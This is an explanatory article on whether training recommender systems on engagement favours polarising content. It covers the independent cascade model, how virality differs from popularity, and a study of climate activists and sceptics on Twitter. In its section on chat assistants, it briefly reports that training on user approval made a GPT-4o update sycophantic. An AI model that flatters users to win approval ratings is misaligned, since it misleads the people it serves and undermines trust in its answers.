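# Does training on engagement favour polarising content? Popularity, virality and the independent cascade model

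## The question and the argument behind it

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items from a large stock of posts, videos or products a person will see, and in what order. Recommender systems fill the home pages of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter). The companies that run them train them largely on engagement, meaning users' recorded likes, replies, reposts and clicks, and the time they spend on each item. Critics often say that this favours content that drives groups apart. Some makers of chat assistants now also train on signs of user approval, so the criticism extends to them.

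The claim that training on engagement favours polarising content combines several claims about what people choose to share, what the software predicts, what happens when those predictions shape the next batch of data, and what the content does to the people who see it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

### How companies train a recommender

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives the usual formal description of a recommender system. A scoring function s(u, i, c) estimates the value of showing item i to user u in context c, which might include the time of day, the device or the user's recent activity. The system scores many candidate items and displays the top ones in descending order of score. On social media the "value" is mostly predicted engagement, and companies obtain the function through training.

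The cycle starts with a feed already in use, where the platform shows people items and logs how they respond, including when they do nothing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimated that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on over half a million videos. Engineers fit a model to the log by adjusting its parameters until, given a person and an item, it predicts the recorded reaction as well as it can. The model relies mostly on past behaviour, such as how similar users reacted to similar posts. When the person next opens the app, a fast first pass narrows the available items to a few hundred candidates, the model scores those, and the feed displays them roughly from highest score to lowest, with some adjustment for variety. The person reacts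 or scrolls on, and the new records are used in the next round of fitting.

That next round of training can come quickly. *DRanker* (2026), which describes the model that orders titles on the Disney+ home page, reports retraining it several times a week on hundreds of millions of samples from several months of viewing.

Companies use engagement because they can measure it quickly. Users react to a post or ignore it almost as soon as they see it, while a goal such as keeping users satisfied for a year does not help a company decide which of two posts to show first. But engagement is only a proxy for what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that it is an imperfect one, because fast, emotional responses are overrepresented in the record of users' behaviour.

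The predictions are also poor for any single person. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Over millions of people, though, small differences between kinds of content show up reliably, and the argument against training on engagement needs only that much accuracy.

A chat assistant writes its own replies instead of ranking existing items, but training it on approval works in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reinforcement-learning stage. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developers rate them with a set of reward signals, then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. If one of those signals predicts what users will like, the procedure is close to a recommender's.

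In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such a signal at Meta. They collected a million examples from the company's chatbot, each marked by whether the user had left a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, and trained a model to predict that reaction. They then trained a chat model to write replies that scored well on the prediction, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on the Love signal received 28% more Love reactions than the version with none. Other projects with the same aim have relied less on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of Meta's social chatbots, built to raise engagement. The main reward came from the judgments of trained annotators, while users' behaviour mostly helped to select training examples.

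### What the terms mean

An exposure is one instance of a system showing an item to a person. An item's popularity is the total number of shares, or other reactions, it has received. Its virality is the probability that a typical person who sees it shares it, after allowing for how active that person is. The more popular of two items can be much less viral. Suppose one post reaches 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 share it, while another reaches 2,000 people, of whom 100 share it. If the two audiences are equally active, the first post is ten times as popular as the second but only one-fifth as viral.

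Xia, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Spread of tweets in climate discussions*, list several things that can raise a tweet's share count without any help from its content. The author may be well known or have many followers. The tweet may start close to people who retweet a great deal, or the platform's display rules may suit it. Luck also compounds, because each retweet puts the tweet in front of more people who might retweet it in turn. To estimate virality separately, they adapted the independent cascade model, in which each person who shares an item gets one chance, with a fixed probability, to pass it to each contact. (Usage varies. Narayanan calls a post viral when it has travelled from person to person and not by one large broadcast. The measure of that shape is structural virality, a different quantity.)

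Amplification is how much more a ranking system shows an item than a baseline would, usually a feed with the newest posts first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used this comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A newest-first feed already reflects the user's decisions about whom to follow, so the comparison measures what ranking adds to those decisions. But this baseline isn't neutral, because, as Narayanan points out, accounts with a large reach tend to gain more under newest-first ordering too.

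"Polarising" is the most troublesome word of the lot, because writers use it in three senses.

- **Raising dislike.** Content polarises if it makes people think worse of their out-group, the side opposed to the one they identify with (their in-group). Milli and colleagues asked about this directly: whether the author of a political tweet was expressing animosity towards the reader's out-group, and how the reader felt about that group afterwards. The wider condition is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.
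- **Pushing opinions apart.** Content polarises if people's views on some matter end up further from one another. Tu and Neumann (2022), in *A Viral Marketing-Based Model For Opinion Dynamics in Online Social Networks*, joined a cascade model to a model of how people revise their opinions. In their simulations polarising content raised the network's polarisation by up to 59%, even when only 0.5% of users began by sharing it, while ordinary marketing campaigns had little effect.
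- **Attracting one group and repelling the other.** This is a fact about how each side receives the content. It could hold of a post that leaves everyone's opinions where they were.

A tweet from October 2019 shows how content can fit one sense and not another. Its author shared a video of a climate march in Alberta, Canada, and told readers to look at how many people had turned out. Xia and colleagues gave the tweet a virality score of 0.155 among climate activists, against 0.035 for a tweet by the same author about deaths from air pollution. (The score is proportional, but not equal, to the chance that an average user who sees the tweet will retweet it.) The researchers labelled the march tweet as showing the strength of the movement, not as criticism of the out-group. The closest it comes to a rebuke is a remark that denying the situation does not help.

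The tweet insults nobody, but the researchers argue that posts like it enthuse activists while hardening climate sceptics' resistance, and so keep sceptics from engaging. They inferred the effect on sceptics, since they measured how each tweet spread inside the group where it mainly circulated and did not survey the other side. If they are right, counting hostile words or filtering for abuse would miss this kind of polarising content.

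### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case against engagement training runs as follows.

1. Within a group, people share content that binds the group and repels the other side more often, per exposure, than they share other content.
2. Training on engagement rewards content for the reactions it draws per exposure.
3. The reactions that carry the most weight in this training are ones that such content draws.
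4. Retraining on the results strengthens the effect.
5. Seeing such content drives people apart.
6. The same holds for chat assistants trained on user approval.

If all six are true, systems trained on engagement select for polarising content, do so more strongly as training continues, and thereby drive their users further apart.

Here, "selecting for" a kind of content means letting it gain share because of how it scores, without anyone intending that result. Suppose two kinds of post each start with half of all exposures, and people react to one kind 2% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If each new round divides exposures in proportion to reactions in the last, the kind with the higher rate gets two thirds of exposures, then four fifths, then eight ninths. Real feeds use more complicated rules, but the example doesn't require an engineer who prefers one kind of post, or even a model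 with a label for it.

Narayanan gives a more everyday example, online advertisements that feature earwax or toenail fungus. Clicks on advertisements are so rare that the system records a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and the people who are disgusted by the picture do not affect the score. Selection can also act on the people who make content. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" in which people who post learn what spreads, which gradually changes the supply of messages.

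Each premise can fail on its own, and some failures would weaken the argument more than others. Premise 1 is a claim about people, and would be true or false even if no ranking system existed. It might hold for climate politics during one fortnight in 2019 but not for most subjects, or the posts that bind a group might not be the ones that repel its opponents.

Premise 2 would fail for a feed that ranked posts by their likes so far, since that number depends on how many people have already seen each post. It would also fail in practice if other rules, such as demoting borderline material, outweighed predicted engagement. Where the premise holds, personalisation matters a lot, because a feed that predicts each viewer's reactions separately can show a post almost only to the group that likes it. The post then loses nothing by repelling the other side.

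Premise 3 depends on weights that companies set and sometimes change. Facebook once counted a reshare as thirty likes, then cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020. A video service that ranks by expected watch time might reward something else. If this premise is false, group-binding posts could be highly shareable and still gain little from the ranking.

If premise 4 were false, the feed would still tilt towards such content, but the tilt would stay the same size. People may tire of what they see too often, which would counteract any build-up. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) presents a formal model in which user behaviour and ranking influence each other, and extra weight on likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. The model shows that such a loop is coherent, but its strength on a given platform has to be measured.

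Premise 5 moves the argument from content to people, where the findings conflict. Clementson contrasts two experiments. In the first, changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election altered what people saw but produced no measurable change in several political attitudes over three months. In a later experiment on X, the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological feed. Engagement training could therefore favour polarising content on a platform where that content has little effect on its readers' attitudes.

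There is a risk of equivocation here too, because premise 1 uses "polarising" to mean attracting one group and repelling the other, while premise 5 is about dislike or diverging opinions. A study which finds that insults make readers angrier at their opponents supports premise 5 for insults, but provides little evidence about the effects of videos of marches.

Premise 6 is the least closely connected to the others. A chatbot's reply usually goes to one person, who need not pass it on, so the sharing behaviour in premise 1 has no obvious counterpart. In a private conversation, training on approval may reward agreement instead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company thought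 the ratings had probably contributed, in combination with other changes. An assistant that agrees with everyone might still push opinions apart by confirming what people on each side already think, but it would do so without producing any post that one group cheers and the other resents.

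## How the independent cascade model separates virality from popularity

The argument against engagement training begins with a claim about how often people share a post when they see it. Share counts alone can't be used to test that claim, because they leave out everyone who saw the post and didn't share it. Platforms rarely publish how many people that was, but researchers can estimate it if they know who follows whom and who shared the post, and have a model of how sharing works. The independent cascade model is one of the simplest such models.

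### One chance per contact

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) contains the definition of the independent cascade model that later work builds on. It cites then-recent studies of the model by the marketing researchers Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, and its own question also came from marketing. If a company can give free samples to only a few people, whom should it choose so that word of mouth spreads the product furthest? Answering this required a rule for how adoption passes from one person to the next.

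The model treats a social network as a directed graph, which is a set of people with arrows between them. An arrow from v to w means that v can influence w, so on Twitter the arrows run from each account to its followers. A person is active once they have adopted or shared the item, and they stay active. When v becomes active, v gets one chance to activate each inactive person w whom v can influence. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p(v, w), regardless of what has happened before. Anyone activated this way gets the same chance to activate others in the next step. The cascade ends when a step produces no new active people.

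In a network of five people, Ben and Cara follow Ana, Dev follows both Ben and Cara, and Eli follows Dev. Each attempt to spread a video from one person to a follower succeeds with probability 0.5, so a coin toss can decide it. Ana posts a video. The toss for Ben comes up heads, so he shares it, but the toss for Cara comes up tails, so she doesn't. In the next step, Ben's share reaches Dev, who also shares the video. Cara makes no attempt to spread it to Dev because she didn't share it. Dev's share then reaches Eli, who doesn't share it, and the cascade ends with two shares from four exposures.

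Kempe and colleagues noticed that it makes no difference when the coins are tossed. We could toss them all before Ana posts anything and mark the arrows that came up heads as "live". The people who share are then those connected to Ana by an unbroken path of live arrows. This makes the chances easy to work out in a small network. Dev shares if at least one of the two routes from Ana is live all the way. Each route has a 0.25 chance of being fully live, and the two have no arrows in common, so Dev's chance is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. Eli's is half of that. Adding up the chances for all four followers gives an average of 1.66 shares.

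The independence of the attempts is a strong assumption. In the other standard model, the linear threshold model, a person becomes active once enough of their contacts are active, so several friends together can activate someone whom none of them would activate alone. *Learning Asynchronous-Time Information Diffusion Models* (2012) describes the independent cascade model as information "push" and the linear threshold model as information "pull". Push is more convenient for measuring virality because it treats every exposure as a separate trial that succeeds or fails.

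### Why share counts mislead

In the five-person network, popularity can vary while the content stays the same. If Ben posts the video instead of Ana, the average number of shares falls from 1.66 to 0.75. If Eli posts it, nobody shares it, because nobody follows Eli.

The number of shares also depends on luck. When Ana posts, there is a one in four chance that both of the first attempts fail and the video gets no shares, and about a one in eleven chance that all four followers share it. Early shares compound, which also exaggerates real differences between posts. A duller video with a probability of 0.25 on every arrow is half as shareable, but it averages only 0.65 shares, well under half the first video's average of 1.66.

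Both effects are much larger in a network the size of Twitter. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015) simulated items spreading among 25 million people by the same one-chance rule, with every item equally infectious. When the links were random, so that people had similar numbers of contacts, the cascades were all about the same size. The researchers then gave the accounts very unequal followings, from ten up to a million. At the settings that best matched Twitter, about one item in a thousand reached at least 100 people, close to the rate they had observed for real links on the platform. Real posts presumably do differ in appeal, but a long list of flops and a few big hits is not evidence of it, because an unequal network produces that pattern even when every item is equally infectious.

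Display rules add a further distortion. Xia and colleagues tested how Twitter showed retweets at the time and found that people who followed the original author saw only the original tweet, however many other accounts they followed had retweeted it. Everyone else saw only the first retweet by an account they followed. Under these rules, Dev would see Ana's video once, even if Ben and Cara had both shared it, and would have a 0.5 chance of sharing it. In the standard model, Dev has two chances to share it, for a combined probability of 0.75. The same video could therefore get more shares from the same people on a platform that displayed every retweet.

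### Working backwards from a cascade

In these examples the probabilities are known, but a researcher has to estimate them from a finished cascade. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the probabilities that would have made the observed events most likely.

Suppose all the arrows in the five-person network have the same unknown probability p. Ana's video had two successes and two failures, so the likelihood of that cascade is p²(1 − p)². This is 0.008 at p = 0.1 and peaks at 0.0625 when p = 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5, which is two shares divided by four exposures. Four exposures establish little about p, however, since the likelihood at p = 0.3 is still about 70% of the peak.

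The calculation is harder when a share has more than one possible cause. If Ben and Cara had both shared the video, and Dev had seen both shares before passing it on, no one could tell which of them had succeeded, so the likelihood would have to include the chance that at least one did. When each arrow has a different probability, there is generally no formula for the best probabilities. *Prediction of Information Diffusion Probabilities for Independent Cascade Model* (Saito, Nakano and Kimura, 2008) supplied the maximum-likelihood method that Xia and colleagues cite. *Finding Influential Nodes in a Social Network from Information Diffusion Data* (Kimura, Saito and colleagues, 2009), a later paper from largely the same group, summarises the method, which writes down the likelihood of the recorded sequences of active people and then searches for the best probabilities by repeated improvement.

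In the model as Kempe and colleagues defined it, each probability is specific to a pair of people. That suits a company looking for influential customers, but virality is meant to be a property of the post. Xia and colleagues therefore made the chance of a retweet depend on the viewer and the tweet, but not on who had passed it along.

### Allowing for how active the viewers are

In their version, a user u who sees tweet T retweets it with probability α_u × r_T. The user's activity, α_u, is the number of times u tweeted or retweeted during the data collection, and r_T is the tweet's virality score. Someone who posts twice as often is therefore twice as likely to retweet any given tweet they see.

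Xia and colleagues illustrate the likelihood with a tweet that three people see. Users u and v retweet it and user w does not. Writing r for the tweet's score, the likelihood is

L(r) = α_u r × α_v r × (1 − α_w r)

The best r is the value at which this product peaks. It is easier to find from the logarithm, which peaks at the same place:

log L(r) = log α_u + log α_v + 2 log r + log(1 − α_w r)

At the peak the slope is zero, which gives

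2/r = α_w / (1 − α_w r), and so r = 2 / (3α_w)

For a larger cascade with S sharers, the same steps lead to the condition that S/r equals the sum of α_w / (1 − α_w r) over everyone who saw the tweet and did not share it. A computer can solve this quickly. If all the viewers have the same activity α and there are E exposures in total, it simplifies to

r = S / (α × E)

Virality is the number of shares divided by the number of exposures, with each exposure weighted by the viewer's activity. This formula holds approximately for a mixed audience, as long as only a small fraction of viewers share.

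Two posts show what the correction does.

| | Tweet A | Tweet B | Tweet B with a busier audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Exposures | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Activity of each viewer | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Virality score r | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.013 |

B is four times as viral as A, despite having fewer shares. But if B's audience is three times as active as A's, most of B's lead comes from its audience's habits, and its score drops to about 0.013. If B's audience were four times as active, the two tweets would score the same.

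Chance also makes these scores uncertain. With 10,000 exposures, the 95% confidence interval for A's score is about 0.008 to 0.012. B had only 1,000 exposures, so the interval for its adjusted score is wider, at roughly 0.009 to 0.017. The two intervals overlap, and after the adjustment there is only weak evidence that B is more viral than A. If the audiences were equally active, B's interval would be 0.028 to 0.052, and the difference would be clear.

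The score avoids most of the problems with share counts. An author with many followers gets more shares but also more exposures, and exposures that don't lead to a retweet lower the score. A lucky early retweet also adds both shares and exposures. If a tweet starts among habitual retweeters, the activity weights are higher, and the display rules determine how many exposures to count. The author's reputation is harder to remove. If people retweet a trusted account more readily than a stranger who posts the same words, r includes the difference, and researchers have to separate it afterwards by comparing tweets from the same author.

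A single score can also hide a split audience. Suppose the first version of tweet B also reached 1,000 equally active people on the opposing side, none of whom shared it. Pooling the two groups would halve its score to 0.02, which describes neither group. Xia and colleagues avoided this by ignoring exposures and retweets outside each tweet's main group.

### What the activity correction leaves open

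The activity of the people who shared, α_u and α_v, drops out of the result. Xia and colleagues say, reasonably, that a tweet should score higher when less active users share it, but their formula doesn't reward this directly. If a tweet reaches 100 people with an activity of 1 and 100 people with an activity of 3, and ten of them share it, the score is about 0.024 when all ten come from the less active half and about 0.025 when they all come from the more active half. The correction instead lowers a tweet's score when its audience as a whole is very active, which helps in comparing tweets with different audiences.

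The activity measure is also imprecise because it counts original tweets as well as retweets, so someone who tweets constantly but rarely retweets is treated as a likely sharer.

The units are also puzzling. The article defines activity as a raw count and mentions no rescaling, but multiplying a raw count by r can easily give a probability above 1. In the three-person example, if w had posted 10 times and u 40 times, r would be about 0.067 and u's "probability" of retweeting would be 2.7.

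The published scores suggest that the researchers rescaled the counts. The likelihood contains a factor of (1 − α_w r) for every viewer who did not share, and it is zero if any of those factors is zero. The best-fitting r must therefore be smaller than 1 divided by the highest activity among the non-sharers. The Alberta march tweet scored 0.155. If the activities were raw counts, no activist who saw the tweet without sharing it could have posted more than six times in the thirteen days of data collection. That is hardly believable, because users in the climate data averaged about 13 tweets and retweets each.

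If the researchers divided every count by the same number, such as the average, each score is multiplied by that number, and the tweets' rankings and the ratios between their scores stay the same. But without knowing that number, a reader can't interpret a score of 0.155 as a 15.5% chance of a retweet.

### Other measures called virality

Much of the research on "viral" content measures something other than virality, such as popularity. *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks* (Weng, Menczer and Ahn, 2013) treated each Twitter hashtag as a meme and judged its virality by its popularity. A hashtag was viral if it appeared in more tweets, or attracted more users, than a chosen percentage of the others. The researchers tried to predict whether a hashtag would pass that threshold from the first 50 tweets containing it. For the top tenth of hashtags by number of users,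 predictions that used the distribution of those tweets among communities (clusters of closely linked users) were over three times as precise as predictions that didn't. Hashtags that appeared in many communities early on tended to become the most popular.

Weng and colleagues' finding that viral memes cross community boundaries could easily mislead someone asking about polarising content. A hashtag that one community shares at every opportunity can't grow much beyond that community, so it may never count as viral in their sense, however high its virality among members. The finding is therefore compatible with premise 1, which concerns how readily people share things inside their own group.

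Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2018), in *Infectivity Enhances Prediction of Viral Cascades in Twitter*, used the same Twitter data and came closer to measuring virality as a rate. They defined a post's infectivity as the probability that a follower retweets it within one time step, set at a day. They estimated it from the first 50 retweets by assuming that all accounts have the same average number of followers, and they did not account for how active each follower was. In simulations, where they knew the true infectivity, the estimates tended to rise with it but accounted for only 5% of the variation. Adding the estimates still improved one type of model's predictions of which posts would set off large cascades. In a simpler statistical model, infectivity was not a significant predictor for the real tweets. Xia and colleagues report no similar simulation test, so the noise in their scores is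 harder to judge.

Structural virality, the measure that Goel and colleagues introduced, is about the shape of a cascade. They drew each cascade as a tree, with a line from every person who shared to the person they got the item from, and calculated the average distance between all pairs of people in it:

ν(T) = (sum of d_ij over all ordered pairs) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of people in tree T, and d_ij is the number of steps between people i and j. A post with 100 shares has a structural virality of 1.98 if all 100 people share it directly from the author, because almost every pair is two steps apart. If each person instead passes the post to exactly one other, the tree is a single chain and the structural virality is 34.

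Goel and colleagues measured the structural virality of about a billion cascades of links on Twitter, from July 2011 to June 2012. The average cascade contained 1.3 people, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100. Among those that did, structural virality was usually low and had little to do with size. For pictures and videos, the median stayed below 3 even in cascades of more than 10,000 reposts, and the correlation with size was about zero. The correlation was only 0.04 for petitions, even though they spread through the longest chains. Only news showed a somewhat stronger link, with a correlation of 0.2. They concluded that popularity depends largely on the size of the biggest single broadcast.

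Structural virality doesn't count the people who saw an item and didn't share it, so it can't replace a sharing rate per exposure. Suppose one in twenty of a celebrity's followers reposts a photo, and the reposters have hardly any followers of their own. The photo's sharing rate of 0.05 is higher than that of either tweet in the table, but its structural virality is close to the minimum. A petition that passes slowly from friend to friend could have a low sharing rate and high structural virality.

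### Comparing cascades of the same size

Structural virality needs careful interpretation even as a description of shape, because larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader just by being larger. Vosoughi and colleagues (2018) reported that false news on Twitter spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true news. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) used the same data to compare sets of true and false cascades with identical sizes. False stories did produce larger cascades, but Juul and Ugander found no significant difference in shape between true and false cascades of the same size. When they also matched Goel and colleagues' videos, pictures, news and petitions by cascade size, the differences in shape remained.

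Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, explains why the differences can vanish. In an idealised network where everyone is in contact with everyone else, the independent cascade model has one setting, the infectiousness of the item. Raising it makes large cascades more common but has no effect on which shapes turn up among cascades of the same size. The intuition comes from a closely related epidemic model, in which any tree of four people takes three infections and four recoveries. Infectiousness affects how likely those events are to happen at all, while the shape depends on their order and on who infects whom. Goel and colleagues had seen much the same in simulations on their unequal network, where more infectious items made bigger cascades but did not look more viral at a given size.

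Juul and Ugander's results are consistent with false news spreading in the same way as true news but being more infectious. Larger cascades alone would be poor evidence that false news is more infectious, because authors with wider reach could also produce them. The matching shapes of true and false cascades of the same size add a little evidence, because a bigger opening broadcast would tend to make a cascade flatter than others of its size. The same check applies to polarising posts. If hostile posts travel in longer chains than friendly ones, cascade size may explain the entire difference, and the authors' reach may explain the size.

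All these comparisons of shape depend on knowing who got a post from whom, and platforms usually hide that. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) explains that Twitter and Bluesky credit every reshare to the original poster in the data they supply, so researchers have to guess the links in between. Goel and colleagues estimated that their own guesses were right about 95% of the time, helped by the many users who named their source. But DeVerna and colleagues found that the trees changed drastically when they rebuilt more than 40,000 of the true and false news cascades under different assumptions, for example that people are more likely to have copied a recent sharer or one with many followers. In a separate test on Twitter data, they ranked users by how many reshares each had caused. The ranking from the platform's own records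 had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.33 with the rankings from rebuilt cascades.

Xia and colleagues' virality score avoids this problem. Because the chance of a retweet depends only on the viewer and the tweet, the likelihood can be calculated from who saw the tweet and who shared it, without deciding who passed it to whom. Xia and colleagues still had to estimate who saw the tweet from follower links and Twitter's display rules, and this estimate omits anyone who found it through a search or a recommendation.

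## What spread among climate activists and sceptics on Twitter

Xia and colleagues used their virality score to study an argument between climate activists and climate sceptics. They scored each tweet within its main camp, so their results are directly relevant to premise 1, the claim that people are especially ready to share what unites their own group and repels the other.

### Two camps with 223 links between them

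The data cover 10 to 22 October 2019. The Nobel Peace Prize was announced on 11 October, and the press had named Greta Thunberg, the Swedish activist whose school strikes had grown into a worldwide movement, as a likely winner. She didn't win, which gave sceptics a new topic. The researchers collected 5.4 million tweets and retweets about Thunberg, climate politics and the prize. They kept those in English that contained the word "climate", dropped replies, and included only users who had posted or retweeted a hashtag combining "climate" with "crisis" or "hoax". That left 317,243 records from 24,770 users.

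They then linked any two users if either had retweeted the other. The largest connected part of this network had 20,628 users and 73,381 links. METIS, a program that searches for the division that cuts the fewest links, split it into 14,812 activists and 5,816 sceptics. Only 223 links, or 0.3%, ran between the two camps. If people had retweeted without regard to camp, about 40% of links would have run between them.

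A program set to find two groups will always return two. In *Opposing positions, dividing interactions, and hostile affect*, a review of 36 studies of online climate polarisation, Van Eck (2024) warns that researchers who look for a split over the scientific consensus will plausibly find one. One study in the review, about a Swiss vote on nuclear power, determined the number of groups from the data and found seven, which talked to each other. People who used the "crisis" and "hoax" hashtags were also more likely to have firm views, so the split among everyone who tweeted about the climate that fortnight was probably less stark.

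Still, the program alone is unlikely to explain a figure of 0.3%. Bassolas, Massachs and colleagues (2024), in *Multifaceted polarisation and information reliability in climate change discussions on social media*, ran METIS on tweets about the 2022 UN climate conference and three other environmental topics. They compared each result with randomly rewired networks in which every user kept the same number of links. The real network was more divided than the random ones in all four cases, although language differences may explain part of the gap for the conference.

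The follower network that Xia and colleagues used to estimate exposures covered the same 20,628 users and had 2,398,028 links.

### From the top 500 tweets to a list of features

The researchers took the 500 most-retweeted tweets in each camp. The minimum was 66 retweets from fellow activists for an activist tweet and 26 from fellow sceptics for a sceptic tweet. They then dropped every author with fewer than three tweets on the list, to compare different tweets by the same person. This left 261 activist tweets and 128 sceptic tweets.

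All three researchers read each of these tweets and recorded whether it mocked someone, used uncivil language, praised the in-group, criticised the out-group, called on others to act, or appealed to science. For activists' tweets only, they also recorded whether the tweet stressed the strength of the climate movement or offered solutions. For sceptics' tweets only, they recorded whether the tweet attacked international organisations, accused someone of hypocrisy, or claimed that climate policy is a front for another agenda.

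The coders agreed unanimously on 86.2% of the answers and settled the rest by vote. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.63, which the researchers call moderate. It is lower than the raw agreement rate presumably because most tweets lack most features, so coders often agree just by answering no. Labelling mistakes would tend to make real differences between tweets look smaller.

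Finally, Xia and colleagues used a group lasso to find out which features predicted virality. A group lasso is a regression, so it estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, but it adds a penalty that shrinks all the effects and removes those that add too little to the predictions. Without the penalty, the regression would also have fitted a lot of noise, because there were so many authors and so few tweets. The lasso is called "group" because it keeps or drops all the author effects together. The researchers set the penalty by checking how well the model predicted tweets it had not been fitted to. A zero in the results therefore means that a feature didn't improve the predictions enough to stay in, which doesn't show that it has no effect.

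### What predicted virality

| Feature of the tweet | Predicted change in virality, activists | Predicted change in virality, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the movement | +12.3% | not in the model |
| Uncivil language | not in the model | +16.2% |
| Call to action | 0 | +14.5% |
| Accusation of hypocrisy | not in the model | +10.1% |
| Criticism of the out-group | +1.5% | −7.9% |
| Praise of the in-group | +0.9% | 0 |
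| Appeal to science | −2.7% | 0 |
| Mockery | 0 | 0 |
| Each hashtag | +0.5% | +1.6% |
| Each mention of another user | +1.7% | +1.1% |
| Author | −32.3% to +46.4% | −27.3% to +26.5% |

The model also gave zeros to solutions among activists, and to conspiracy claims and attacks on international organisations among sceptics.

Movement strength was the strongest feature among activists and incivility was the strongest among sceptics, but each is missing from the other camp's model. The researchers coded movement strength only for activists. They listed incivility as a feature for both camps, but the activist results have no entry for it. The study therefore can't show that incivility works better on sceptics than on activists.

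Who wrote a tweet mattered more for its virality than any feature of its content. By the model's estimate, the same activist tweet would be about 2.2 times as viral from the most favourable author as from the least favourable. Among sceptics the ratio is 1.7. These ratios compare the extremes among up to 87 activist and 42 sceptic authors, so some of the range is probably chance. The author effects may also reflect errors in the exposure estimates, for instance if Twitter's ranking showed some people's tweets more often than the follower links imply.

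Calls to action did nearly as well as incivility among sceptics, though the researchers say little about them in their discussion. Their example is an appeal to vote for the People's Party of Canada that credits the party with making it possible to call the climate crisis a hoax and say that immigration is too high. Canada held a federal election on 21 October 2019, the day before data collection ended. The Alberta march tweet, its author's most viral in the sample, also carried an election hashtag. The campaign may have helped calls to action spread that fortnight.

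Pairs of tweets by the same author illustrate the scores. One activist's most viral tweet in the sample scored 0.125. It praised Thunberg as intelligent and compassionate and said the attacks on her came from frightened, hateful adults. The same activist's least viral tweet, about melting ice opening an Arctic route to container ships, scored 0.035. One sceptic's complaint that schools had replaced sewing and woodwork with "BS Socialism" and fake climate change scored 0.190, while the same sceptic's joke about California's ban on plastic straws scored 0.037.

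These pairs fit the results in the table, but the features leave much of the difference within each pair unexplained. Based on the tweets' labels, the model predicts that the activist's tweet about Thunberg would be about 5% more viral than the one about the Arctic, but it was more than three times as viral. For the sceptic's pair, the model predicts that the complaint about schools would be 16% more viral than the joke, but it was five times as viral. Large gaps are expected when comparing each author's best and worst tweets. Even so, luck or features the researchers had not coded accounted for most of the difference in how well tweets spread.

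### Popular themes that were not viral

Most of the sceptics' most-shared tweets mocked or accused supporters of climate action. They used words such as "greta", "aoc" (for the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez), "private" and "jet" far more often than activists' top tweets, which favoured "crisis", "action" and "act". The frequency of attacks in these tweets does not show that sceptics reward them, because mockery dropped out of the sceptic model and criticism of the out-group lowered virality. Uncivil language was less common than either and raised virality the most.

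Attacks may have filled the list simply because sceptics wrote so many of them. Xia and colleagues coded only the top tweets, so they couldn't check whether attacks were rarer among tweets that few people shared.

The −7.9% for criticism has to be combined with the other effects. A tweet that calls campaigners hypocrites also criticises them, so it will usually carry both labels. One example in the article contrasts an Australian Green politician's call for a climate emergency with the 58 flights the politician had taken that year. The effects multiply (1.101 × 0.921 = 1.014), so an accusation of hypocrisy is predicted to be 10% more viral than another kind of attack, but only 1.4% more viral than a tweet that attacks nobody. By the same calculation, an uncivil attack is predicted to be 7% more viral than a polite tweet without an attack. The sceptic results therefore give little support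 to the idea that hostility towards the other side is viral in itself.

The researchers suggest two further reasons why criticism did worse among sceptics than among activists. Activists mostly criticised governments, which many people consider acceptable targets, while sceptics criticised individuals, which may appeal to fewer people on their own side. People may also lose interest in a pattern they see repeatedly. The researchers tested neither idea. The second fits calls to action, which were common in activists' popular tweets and made no difference there, but it doesn't fit tweets about the movement's strength, which activists also shared often and which were still the most viral kind.

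### What a sample of hits leaves out

Starting from the most-retweeted tweets creates its own problem, because a widely followed activist can reach 66 retweets with an ordinary tweet, while an activist with few followers needs one that an unusually large share of viewers retweet.

Suppose that half of the rude tweets and half of the polite ones have a sharing rate of 5%, and the rest have a rate of 1%. The rude tweets come from accounts that reach 2,000 people, and the polite ones from accounts that reach 10,000. The polite tweets get 500 or 100 retweets, so they all make the list, with an average sharing rate of 3%. The rude tweets get 100 or 20, so only those with the 5% rate make the list. Rude tweets on the list therefore appear two thirds more viral than polite ones, even though tone has no effect on the sharing rate.

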